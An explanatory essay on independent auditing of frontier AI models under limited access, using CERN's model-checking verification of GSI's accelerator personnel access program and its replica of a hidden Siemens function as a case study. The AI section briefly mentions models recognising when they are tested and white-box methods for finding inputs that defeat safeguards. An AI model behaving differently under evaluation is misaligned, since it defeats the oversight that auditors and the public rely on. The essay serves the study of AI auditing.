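# Auditing frontier AI systems with undisclosed internals: lessons from CERN's verification service for safety software

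## Independent verification and the kinds of access it rests on

Independent verification means that people who did not build a system check a claim about it. Engineers rely on it for software whose failure can kill, in spacecraft, submarines and industrial plants, and AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their models in a similar way. Verifiers often cannot see the whole system. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, verified a safety program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, the program used ready-made functions whose code the manufacturer hides from its customers. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, hide far more. Whether a service like CERN's could work for them depends on what a verifier can justifiably conclude about a system it sees only in part.

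### Why the maker's own checks do not suffice

Part of the reason is psychological. A development team cannot be completely objective about its own work, according to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation). Hiring more people does not help, because even a quality team inside the developer regards the product as partly its own. The Space Shuttle and the International Space Station had the agency's best engineers, yet people were finding faults well into operations. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of an early-1990s report on the Shuttle's software, describes similar experience at the US Air Force. Outside teams had caught errors that would otherwise have gone undetected, and the Air Force believed that just having a capable outside team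 present made developers more careful. This is a satisfied customer's testimony rather than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with NASA's account.

The other part is financial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which a company competing on capability, speed and market position also decides whether its own product is too risky to release. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can follow when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. Buyers mostly lack the expertise to investigate for themselves, and some insurers exclude AI harms altogether because the risks are too poorly understood. Without an outside check, a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one while spending less on precautions.

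The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes three kinds of outsiders that developers use: assessors who re-check a company's tests, assessors who apply their own methods, and specialists who supply expertise the company lacks. A biologist who helps design a company's tests may well make the model safer, but that help gives the public no independent reason to believe the results.

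### What independence means

NASA and the National Academies both divide independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Technically independent verifiers did not help develop the system and form their own understanding of it. The National Academies also want them to use their own analysis tools or, where that is impractical, to separately test any tools they share with the developers, since a fault in a shared tool could hide the same error from both teams. Managerially independent verifiers belong to a different organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developer's approval. Financial independence requires someone outside the development organisation to control the budget, so that the developer cannot withhold funds from an unwelcome inquiry.

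The US Navy achieved all of this for its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and another verify it. The committee placed what it called embedded verification at the opposite extreme. In this arrangement, the checkers belong to the developer's staff, answer to the same managers and use the same checklists. They give feedback quickly, but they are liable to approve a faulty group decision without noticing. The term now means something different in AI, where an embedded evaluator is employed by another organisation but works inside the company with access close to an employee's. This evaluator can keep the managerial and financial independence that the committee's embedded teams lacked, though the peer pressure of shared work may remain. Keeping verifiers at a distance also has a drawback, as the Air Force found that the farther a team was from daily development,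 the later its findings arrived.

Arranging how a verifier is paid is harder than keeping it separate from the developer. When a NASA contractor chooses and pays its own verifier, the agency may set up another team to check that the verification takes place and that the findings reach the right people. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also cite Enron as an example of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules elsewhere treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor may struggle to stay within that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This rule is sensible and easy to check,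 but an evaluator without shares may still hesitate to report bad news if the company can decline to invite it back.

### Testing, formal verification and auditing

Suppose a door leads into a room where a particle beam runs, and the door must stay locked while the beam is on. A programmable logic controller (PLC) controls the lock. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and sets outputs in a fixed, repeating cycle. The specification, or written requirement, is that in every cycle, if *beam* = 1 then *lock* = 1. Now suppose the programmer makes a small mistake, so that when someone presses the release button, the program reads the beam value stored in the previous cycle instead of the current one. If they press it in the same cycle that the beam comes on, the stored value is still 0 and the door unlocks.

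A tester switches the beam on, presses the button a few seconds later and finds that the lock holds. A hundred repetitions give the same result, but each covers only one sequence of events. If the controller has 20 on/off inputs, a single cycle allows 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and three consecutive cycles allow 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. Testing can reveal an error, but it cannot show that none exists unless the tester has tried every case that matters.

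Formal verification uses mathematics instead of the trials. In model checking, the form most relevant here, software translates the program into a mathematical model and searches it exhaustively for behaviour that violates the requirement. This is feasible because the search covers the program's possible states, not every history that could lead to them. The door program remembers only one bit, the previous beam value, so it has two states. Combined with 2²⁰ possible inputs, these give about two million cases, which cover sequences of any length. The search either proves that the requirement always holds or returns the exact sequence that violates it, in this case beam off, then beam on and button pressed together.

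Formal verification gives a much stronger result than a test, within limits. The result covers only the model and the requirement as written, not a rusted bolt or a second door that everyone forgot. Engineers assign such omissions to validation, which checks whether a system meets its real purpose, whereas verification checks whether it meets its specification. The checking tool may also contain bugs, as Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, their account of the CERN project. A proof about a complete program also requires knowing the exact behaviour of every part, so a hidden function obstructs a proof far more than it does a test.

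An auditor of the same door would ask whether the program on the controller is the one the engineers verified, who has permission to change it, and whether maintenance staff habitually bypass the lock. The evidence comes from records, interviews and inspection as well as tests. An audit can therefore catch failures that no analysis of the code would find, but its conclusion usually rests on samples and on what people choose to show the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point to a lasting "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

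Outside checking of AI models has so far consisted mainly of testing, with some auditing. Nobody can write "the model will not help to make a weapon" as a formula over inputs and outputs, as one can for the door's requirement. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly than proof, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. As with other software, tests of an AI model can find no fault even when one exists. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety arguments.

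### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Software testers describe levels of access as boxes, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the same terms to AI. With **black-box access**, the verifier can only give inputs and see outputs. At the door, these are the button, the beam switch and the lock. **Grey-box access** adds some internal signals. A verifier who could watch the stored beam value would soon notice that it lags one cycle behind the beam. **White-box access** lets the verifier examine the whole program and run experiments on it.

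The internals of a large language model are numbers. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model does. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a text, and gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result. A grey-box verifier might receive the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and so notice a dangerous answer that the model came close to producing. A white-box verifier can use gradients to calculate which inputs are likely to defeat the safeguards, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short course of further training, which may reveal a dormant harmful ability. An engineer can follow the door's program line by line, but a frontier model's billions of weights have no such plain meaning, so white-box access allows better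 experiments but does not provide a proof.

Casper and colleagues add two kinds of access. With "de facto white-box" access, the verifier can run any experiment on the internals through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and internal test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the black-, grey- and white-box categories only for access to the model itself, and treats information and time separately. Time can be the tightest limit, as when two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

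How much a verifier can learn from black-box access is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and the results are faithful to how that system would behave in practice. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, including input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated and object that there are too many possible inputs to explore, so the findings reflect what the tester thought to try. The argument that test results are faithful to behaviour in practice has also weakened as models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness,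 a model's ability to tell that it is under test, among the main limitations of testing only the finished model. This limitation does not apply to the door's controller, which behaves the same way whoever presses the button.

### What AI developers withhold, and why

A developer may withhold the weights, the training data, the code, the designs of its safeguards, the results of its internal tests and the knowledge of its staff. Developers fear theft of the weights most, because anyone who copies them has the model and can train the safeguards out of it. They keep data and code secret largely because these would help a rival build something similar, and privacy law also restricts access to some datasets. Even partial access can reveal information a developer wants to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that a verifier who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and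 architecture.

Misuse is the main concern with disclosing safeguards and some test results. A description of the filter that blocks questions about pathogens would also help people get around it, and companies already omit details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios from their publications. Staff knowledge raises different problems because much of it may not be written down. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to an alarming result. A verifier must learn about these procedures from people and internal records, and one who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

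Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. California law lets developers redact, for similar reasons, the safety documents it requires them to publish. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security as grounds for redaction, and the law firm ZwillGen adds public safety.

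Public disclosure has been limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before. The index had changed its indicators and added companies since the previous edition, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but most of the companies in both editions scored lower in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the least disclosed topics. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

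Developers have good reasons for secrecy, but it also suits them. Charnock and colleagues count reputational damage among the risks of wider access, and a reader of a redacted report cannot tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect weights and training data. Brundage and colleagues want access that is deep enough to satisfy the auditor and secure enough to satisfy the company. The disagreement is over who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, the verifier gives up part of its managerial independence before the work begins.

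### Three questions for every case

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it. So it makes sense to ask first what the verifier saw, whether the verification is of a lock or a language model. The answer includes the kind of access, the version of the system, the time available and who chose the material, since a hundred documents that the developer picked may be worth less than ten that the verifier picked.

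The parties may protect secrets with technical safeguards, such as an interface that permits experiments but no copying; physical ones, such as a secure room on the company's premises; or legal ones, such as a nondisclosure agreement. One precedent is the "clean team" used in company takeovers, whose members see confidential papers but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Safeguards can also limit the evidence that reaches the public, most directly when the contract lets the developer remove information from the verifier's published report (a redaction right).

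The hardest question is what the result proved, and it can be answered only if the audit tested a definite claim. Evidence can settle a claim such as "the door is locked whenever the beam is on", but not one as vague as "the model is safe". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes assessments that try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. The date of a finding also matters, because AI companies change their systems so often that, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, parts of an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

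CERN's work for GSI can be compared with AI on all these points. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, outside experts examined a program on which people's safety depends. Separate teams handled requirements, programming and verification, and the manufacturer of some components kept their code secret from everyone involved. As far as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues know, no organisation had previously trusted another to formally verify a complete safety-critical PLC project in real use.

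## How CERN verified GSI's personnel safety program

### The access system at FAIR

GSI is building FAIR, an accelerator complex for research with ions and antiprotons, at its site in Darmstadt. FAIR can serve several experiments at once, and staff need to maintain one area while the beam runs in another. The Personnel Access System (PAS) keeps people away from the beam. If its program failed, a door might open onto a live beam, or the beam might enter an area where someone was working.

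In *The Personnel Access System for FAIR* (2023), Gaßmann, Salinas and colleagues counted 19 protected areas with 86 doors, and expected 34 areas with about 111 doors in the medium term. At a main entrance, a worker scans a code on their personal dosimeter and then their hand, and the system confirms their identity from the vein pattern. In one access mode, each person also takes a key on the way in, and the system blocks the beam until every key is back.

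A safety switch on each door stops the beam if anyone enters without permission. The design is meant to let the rest of FAIR keep running when this happens, so each area has a Beam Off Group for every beamline that leads into it. Each group consists of two or more devices, such as two bending magnets. When the group switches to its safe state, these devices keep the beam out of that area without stopping it elsewhere. FAIR had nine such groups in 2023.

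The system runs on Siemens safety PLCs. *Working Together for Safer Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, reports that engineers can use the same modular program in every area by changing its configuration variables. This saves engineering work, but each safety requirement then has to hold for every possible configuration as well as every possible input.

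GSI has not published the number of combinations, but CERN has for a similar access system at one of its own accelerators, the Super Proton Synchrotron. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) describes one function of about 700 lines that decides whether the doors in a zone are safe. Its inputs and configuration variables total 1,846 bits, which gives 2¹⁸⁴⁶, or about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵, combinations. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

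### Three teams and two standards

CERN joined the project to write the software and later became its verifier. According to CERN's *Development of a PLC software prototype for the FAIR Personnel Access System*, a CERN fellow started on the software in April 2020. GSI wrote the functional specification for the Beam Off Groups, and CERN wrote the more detailed technical specification and the code. By November 2021 the prototype had passed its tests on GSI's hardware, and GSI (2021) listed formal verification among its ideas for further collaboration. That month, Bär and Roderick (2021), in *Controls Topics*, reported an understanding in principle that GSI would finance 6 to 12 months of a full-time post at CERN to verify the code.

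The two laboratories then divided the work among three teams. Requirement engineers at GSI, who knew the physical system best, wrote the program's requirements and gave them to the other two teams. Developers at CERN shared their program with GSI and with a separate team of CERN verifiers, who compared the code with the requirements. When the code did not match the requirements, the verifiers informed GSI, so the developers could not filter the findings before the client saw them. GSI's engineers then worked with the developers to find the cause. The verifiers checked the corrected code or requirements, and the cycle continued until they found no more discrepancies.

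The 2023 paper also mentions PLC developers at GSI, but the 2025 account places the development team at CERN. GSI may have done some of the programming after the prototype, which still needed adapting for the full installation.

The division into teams follows IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, two standards for functional safety, which means safety that depends on an active system responding to a hazard. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that when PLCs appeared in the 1980s, many engineers doubted they belonged in such systems. Engineers understood relays well, but a software fault could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered it. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, set out general principles for safety-related electronics and software, and IEC 61511 applies them to the process industry. Accelerator laboratories have no standard of their own, so they tend to use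 these two.

Both standards recommend formal methods but do not require a proof. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), IEC 61508 recommends them at several stages of software development, depending on how critical the component is, and IEC 61511 recommends them for specifying requirements.

The process-industry standard IEC 61511-1 sets a modest minimum for independence. Its clause 12.5.2, which the safety consultancy Kenexis reads out in a podcast, calls for review by "a competent person not involved in the original development". The reviewer must document the approach and the results. The next clause requires verifiers to confirm that the program meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. An exhaustive search suits the second check better than testing, provided someone has written a requirement that rules out the unintended behaviour.

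### One requirement's path through PLCverif

CERN built its verification tool, PLCverif, for engineers who are not specialists in model checking, and released it as open-source software in September 2020. The process starts with a requirement, which GSI's engineers could write in several forms. One of these is a cause-and-effect matrix, a table that shows which inputs must be on or off for an output to be true. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give an abstract example with four inputs. Suppose that the output is permission to run the beam past an area, and that the inputs have the following meanings:

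| Input | Meaning when true | Beam permitted |
|---|---|---|
| In_1 | All doors are closed | A1 |
| In_2 | All keys are back | A1 |
| In_3 | First magnet is on | NA2 |
| In_4 | Second magnet is on | NA2 |

Inputs with the same label belong together, and N means that the input must be false. The beam may therefore run if the doors are closed and the keys are back, or if both magnets that could steer it into the area are off. As a formula, this is

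Out_1 = (In_1 ∧ In_2) ∨ (¬In_3 ∧ ¬In_4),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

The verifier can turn the formula into a formal requirement by inserting it into the program as an assertion, a special comment stating what must be true at that point. The verifier can also fill the gaps in a fixed English sentence, such as one stating that if one condition holds at the end of a cycle, another must hold too. PLCverif has a precise logical translation for each such sentence, so the verifier does not have to write the logic.

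Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between the two magnet conditions, so the program permits the beam when only one magnet is off. PLCverif translates the program into a control-flow automaton, a graph whose points are positions in the program and whose arrows carry the conditions and assignments for moving between them. Here the graph is a short loop that accepts any values for the four inputs, calculates the output, checks it against the assertion and starts the next cycle. In a larger program, PLCverif also removes the parts of the graph that cannot affect the requirement being checked.

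PLCverif then passes the graph to a model checker, a separate program that searches for a path on which the comparison fails. On one such path, the doors are open, a key is missing, the first magnet is on and the second is off. The safety program permits the beam in this case, although the requirement forbids it. Six of the 16 possible input combinations break the requirement, but a tester who tried only both magnets on and both magnets off would miss all six. PLCverif reports the failing set of values, called the counterexample, using the safety program's own variables. It can also write the values to a file so that engineers can replay the failure in a simulator or on a real controller (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022).

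A computer could try all 16 combinations of four inputs, but it could not try every combination of 1,846 bits. Some model checkers instead turn the program and the requirement into one large logical formula and look for values that would make the program break the requirement. A proof that no such values exist covers every combination at once. For the door function at the Super Proton Synchrotron, PLCverif completed all 16 checks in 41 seconds and found no violation. It took 147 seconds to find a real bug in another function of that system, which controls changes between beam and access modes. The bug was in the conditions for releasing an access key. The programmers had left out some variables, and they corrected the program before the system went into service.

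Fernández and colleagues found that the method could not exhaustively search other functions in the same system because they had too many inputs and configuration variables. Engineers can split a large program into modules and verify each one, but in 2022 CERN had not found a general way to combine the results for PLC projects. The 2023 paper places the GSI work at the level of module testing. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that CERN verified a complete project, but this does not necessarily mean that CERN obtained a single proof about all its modules running together.

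Checking modules separately can also cause false alarms. If one module always sends 0 to the next, a checker run on only the second module will still cover the case where that module receives 1, and may report a violation that can never occur. The verifier then has to add the assumption that the first module always sends 0 and confirm that it holds. GSI's engineers might have known such a fact so well that they never wrote it down.

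### What the verifiers found

In 2023, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported 26 discrepancies for the Beam Off Group program: 9 in the specification, 8 in the implementation and 9 in the documentation. In the specification findings, the program did what GSI's safety engineers wanted but didn't match the written requirements, so the engineers changed the requirements. The implementation findings were bugs, many of which changed the priority between two conditions. The documentation findings were smaller defects in requirements whose meaning was right, such as a misspelled variable or a missing scenario.

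Fewer than a third of the discrepancies therefore called for a change to the code. This agrees with the verification team's earlier experience. One member, Borja Fernández Adiego, told a CERN meeting in December 2021 that specification was the main source of problems (Apollonio, Todd and Schramm, 2021, *RAS Working Group meeting*). A wrong requirement is dangerous even when the program is correct, because the next programmer may follow the requirement.

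A model checker can show that the program and the requirement conflict, but not which of them is wrong. GSI's engineers had to decide that, and in the nine specification findings they decided the program was right. If they misjudged what the system needed, the program and the requirement would now match but both be wrong.

The counts also don't show how serious the errors were, and no published account covers whether any of the eight bugs could have exposed a person to the beam. GSI called the prototype's tests very successful in 2021, but those tests did not necessarily miss the eight bugs, because the code may have changed before the verifiers examined it. There are no comparable counts for the program that controls the areas and their doors. By 2025, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had reported that the PLC program fully matched its formal requirements.

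The 2025 account includes simplified examples of incomplete requirements from several CERN projects. The simplest is a pair of sensible but ambiguous requirements. If *v1_up* is true, the program sets *v_out* to true, and if *v1_down* is true, it resets *v_out* to false. Neither requirement covers the case in which both inputs are true in the same cycle.

A PLC executes its instructions in order, and a later instruction overwrites the result of an earlier one. *v_out* therefore ends the cycle false if the programmer writes the two rules in the order given and true if the programmer reverses them, although both programs follow the text. If *v_out* permitted the beam, the order of two lines would decide whether people were protected when the signals conflicted. A model checker exposes the problem because it tries the case where both inputs are true, and one of the two requirements must fail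 in that case.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues offer three ways to repair the text. The engineers can state which rule has priority, record that the inputs are never true together (if the physical equipment guarantees it), or write each rule so that it applies only when the other input is false. The last option removes the conflict but makes *v_out* keep its previous value when both inputs are true, so someone still has to decide whether that is safe.

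### The earlier work for ITER

CERN had already verified software on a smaller scale for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Operators in ITER's control room sometimes need to override a protective signal, for example during maintenance. To prevent an accidental override, the control room and the PLC exchange three pairs of messages, and the PLC accepts the command only if the right codes arrive in the right order and in time. *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications* (Fernández, Darvas and colleagues, 2017) describes how CERN checked the PLC's side of this exchange, two connected program blocks totalling about 1,500 lines.

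The developers expected the program to satisfy one basic requirement, that the PLC acknowledge a correct first message. PLCverif found a violation in 29 seconds. The requirement did not account for messages addressed to a different PLC, which the program rightly discards. It also did not account for communication faults or times when operators had disabled the override function. After the team allowed for these cases, a violation remained, and ITER's experts were still investigating it when the paper appeared.

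Other counterexamples showed a signal being overridden although some messages had arrived out of order, or an operation going ahead after the control room had asked to abort it. The team left ITER to decide whether these were real faults, mistakes in the requirements or inaccuracies in the verification. The team did not verify the control-room software, which has its own checks. They also used the model checker to learn how the program behaved. They gave it a requirement they knew to be false, that nobody could override a signal, and the counterexample showed a successful override step by step.

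The ITER work covered one safety mechanism and was unfinished at publication, whereas GSI asked CERN to verify its whole PLC project. The wider scope made the client's requirements more important, because verifiers can choose a well-documented module for a trial but must work with whatever documentation exists for a whole project. CERN also had to handle every ready-made function the program used, including those PLCverif did not yet support.

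### How independent the CERN team was

CERN's verifiers easily meet the requirement in IEC 61511 for a reviewer who took no part in development. They were different people from the programmers and brought a tool that PLC developers do not normally use. They might not meet a stricter standard of independence, because both teams had the same employer.

IEC 61508 distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. It applies these levels to functional safety assessment, which is separate from code verification, but they are still a useful measure of a verifier's independence. According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, which reproduces guidance on the standard, a company's own unit can count as an independent organisation if its management and other resources are separate from those of the main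 development. CERN's verifiers belonged to its industrial controls group. The published accounts do not identify the developers' group or where the two lines of management met, so an outsider cannot tell which level the arrangement reached.

The funding arrangement was better, because GSI agreed to pay for the verification and wanted the errors found, since its staff would depend on the program. The verifiers also published that they had found eight bugs in the program, which the 2025 account says their own colleagues had developed. This is some evidence that sharing an employer did not keep them from reporting errors.

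The bigger risk in having CERN employ both the developers and the verifiers may be that the two teams shared assumptions. The developers had drafted the detailed technical specification and written the code. If the verifiers took any of their requirements from that specification, a misunderstanding of what GSI wanted could have ended up in both the program and the requirements they checked it against. GSI's engineers were the main protection against this because they supplied the requirements and reviewed each discrepancy.

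Everything public about the result comes from people who took part. The two papers on the collaboration have authors at CERN, GSI and TU Wien, and neither describes an outside team repeating the verification or a safety authority accepting it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call the service cost-effective but give no price, working hours or comparison with another method. Bär and Roderick's slides give a planned 6 to 12 months of staff time, but no final figure has appeared. The work probably took considerable effort, since Fernández Adiego told the December 2021 meeting that creating the models for CERN's PLC work had been a big investment. The papers also give no confidentiality terms. CERN and GSI had signed a contract addendum for developing the prototype, but Bär and Roderick noted in November 2021 that the two laboratories' wider collaboration on control systems had no formal addenda.

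### What Siemens kept hidden

CERN and GSI appear to have withheld little from each other. The verifiers had the whole application program and its requirements, and could consult the people who had written both. They had white-box access to the code that CERN and GSI had produced themselves, so they could trace a counterexample through it line by line.

The hidden parts were know-how-protected functions that come ready-made in TIA Portal, Siemens's programming environment. The ones CERN had to deal with included an emergency stop, a counter and FDBACK, which GSI's program used often. FDBACK raises an error if a device's feedback signal doesn't match its command within a set time. The papers do not name Siemens among the collaborating teams, or mention anyone asking the company for the code or for confirmation of how it behaves.

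Siemens withheld only a few standard components, each with a manual and a narrow purpose, and CERN could inspect the program that controlled the doors and beams. But CERN could not leave the withheld components out of the proof, because the rest of the program reacts to errors raised by one of them, FDBACK. So CERN wrote its own versions of the hidden functions, based on Siemens's documentation and simulations, and verified GSI's program using them. Any requirement that depends on a hidden function is proved for the real system only if CERN's version behaves like the original.

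## What can be proved about a protected function from outside

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they built CERN's replica of FDBACK, one of the functions Siemens keeps hidden. Readers can work out from their account how much CERN established about the function without seeing its code.

### How CERN rebuilt FDBACK

FDBACK detects when a switch fails to follow its command. Suppose a PLC powers a magnet through a contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch. An auxiliary contact opens when the contactor's main contacts close, and a wire carries its state back to the PLC. The feedback should soon read 0 when the PLC's command is 1, and 1 when the command is 0. If it does not change within a set time, perhaps because the main contacts have welded together, FDBACK sets its output ERROR to 1 and keeps it there. The programming manual, Siemens' *SIMATIC Safety* (2022), lists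 five on/off inputs, a time setting and four outputs for FDBACK.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain their method on a simplified version with three inputs, ON, FEEDBACK and ACK, and one output, ERROR. In this version, ON should be 0 and FEEDBACK should be 1. If the inputs differ from these values for more than two cycles, ERROR becomes 1 and stays there until someone acknowledges it through ACK. The simplified version omits much of what the original does, which is to track a device when it switches on as well as off. It keeps the timer and the memory, which make such functions awkward to model.

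The engineers started from the manual. They built a small project in TIA Portal that contained only FDBACK, ran it in Siemens's simulator, PLCSIM, changed the inputs by hand and noted the outputs. PLCSIM does not let users force the inputs of a safety function directly, so the engineers connected them to ordinary variables that they could change. They simulated every situation in the manual, added runs where the behaviour was unclear, and recorded the results in a spreadsheet as a timing diagram. The diagram for the simplified version has six cycles:

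| Cycle | ON | FEEDBACK | ACK | ERROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The spreadsheet automatically turned each row into code that sets the inputs for that cycle and an assertion about the output, such as "if cycle = 4, then ERROR = 1". An engineer then wrote the replica by hand. In every cycle, it applies the first of these rules that fits:

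1. If ERROR is already 1, wait for ACK. When ACK is 1, reset the timer and set ERROR to 0.
2. If the inputs deviate from ON = 0 and FEEDBACK = 1, run the timer. When it reaches 400 ms, set ERROR to 1.
3. Otherwise, reset the timer.

The published code is written for a 200 ms cycle. ON changes to 1 in cycle 2 and starts the timer. The timer reaches 200 ms in cycle 3 and 400 ms in cycle 4, where ERROR becomes 1. In cycle 5, ON is back at 0, but ERROR stays at 1 under the first rule because nobody has acknowledged it. ACK clears it in cycle 6.

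The paper's appendix gives a cycle of 100 ms and a delay of 200 ms, which is again two cycles. The two settings cannot be combined, because with a 400 ms timer and 100 ms cycles, ON would return to 0 before the timer ran out, and the error in the table would never appear.

In the last step, PLCverif ran the replica through the six cycles and checked the assertions. A failed assertion would have produced a counterexample, and the engineers would have had to find and correct the mistake. They wrote a separate assertion for each cycle because a single long one would have made the cause of a failure harder to find. The work was finished when the diagrams covered everything in the manual and no assertion failed. The original FDBACK required six spreadsheets of 25 cycles each and a replica of about 100 lines. At 200 ms per cycle, each spreadsheet represents five seconds of operation.

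### Agreement on the simulated scenarios

PLCverif proves that CERN's replica gives the outputs in the spreadsheets. Where a spreadsheet fixes every input, the model checker does little more than run the replica once. The evidence about Siemens's code comes from the simulations, which are ordinary black-box tests.

In 2023, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote that their approach gave "a formal assurance" that the replicas and the originals were equivalent. The accurate wording is in the 2025 account, where the claim is only that the replica behaves like the original "with respect to all the simulated scenarios".

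Even the later claim needs a small qualification. The table allows any value of ACK in the first three cycles, so the model checker tries all eight combinations on the replica. The published simulation screenshots show ACK at 0 until the engineer acknowledges the error, and nobody reports simulating all eight cases on the original. The idea that ACK has no effect before an error probably comes from the manual and common sense.

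A difference between the simplified replica and the original shows how much can escape such a table. According to Siemens, when FDBACK requires an acknowledgement, only a rising edge at ACK clears the error, which means that ACK has to change from 0 to 1. In the simplified replica, ACK only has to be 1. Both rules pass the six-cycle table, because ACK is 0 in cycle 5 and 1 in cycle 6. They give different results if ACK is 1 from the start:

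| Cycle | ON | FEEDBACK | ACK | ERROR if ACK = 1 clears it | ERROR if only a rising edge clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This could happen in a real plant if the acknowledgement button jammed. FDBACK has a diagnostic signal for a permanent 1 at ACK, and the manual lists a defective button or a wiring fault as the possible causes. The acknowledgement is a safety measure, and Siemens forbids users from switching it off unless something else prevents the process from restarting automatically.

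With the simplified replica, the model checker might report a violation that cannot occur, because the replica cleared an error that the original would have kept. It would also never examine a case in which ERROR and ACK both stay at 1 for two consecutive cycles, so it might miss a real bug in how the program responds to a jammed button.

This is an illustration, and nobody has reported such a fault in the full model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues knew about the rising edge, since they mention it when describing the simulations, and they simplified the function only to explain their method.

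The six-cycle table covers eight of the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, input sequences that three on/off inputs allow over six cycles. Over 25 cycles, three inputs allow 2⁷⁵ sequences, about 4 × 10²², and all five of the original's on/off inputs allow 2¹²⁵. The real spreadsheets may also have left some inputs open, but even with 30 open values in each, they would cover fewer than seven billion sequences in total.

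The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because most of the sequences repeat the same few behaviours, and an engineer who understands the function can pick the ones that matter. But CERN's engineers picked theirs from the manual, so if FDBACK does something Siemens did not document, they would have had no reason to simulate it.

Timing is less exact in the original than in the replica. Siemens gives the controller's internal clock a tolerance of up to 4 ms for settings up to 200 ms and up to 2 per cent for longer ones, with further variation depending on when the function updates its time. For a setting of 400 ms, 2 per cent is 8 ms, which can move an error into the next cycle if the timer runs out near the boundary between cycles. The replica uses cycles of a fixed length. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that the length is irrelevant because only the cycle in which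 the timer's output switches matters, but that cycle can vary in the original.

The simulations probably could not have shown this variation. The screenshots show a feedback time of four seconds, and an engineer was changing the values by hand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest automating the process with PLCSIM Advanced, another Siemens simulator, which a program can run one cycle at a time.

### What experiments can show about a hidden machine

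In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states, where the present state and the input determine what happens next. He proved that no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind. Whatever inputs the experimenter has tried, another machine would have given the same outputs so far but will behave differently later. One can build it by adding a counter that changes the first machine's behaviour just after the experiment ends. If a version of FDBACK stopped reporting errors after its millionth cycle, a test of a million cycles would not reveal the fault.

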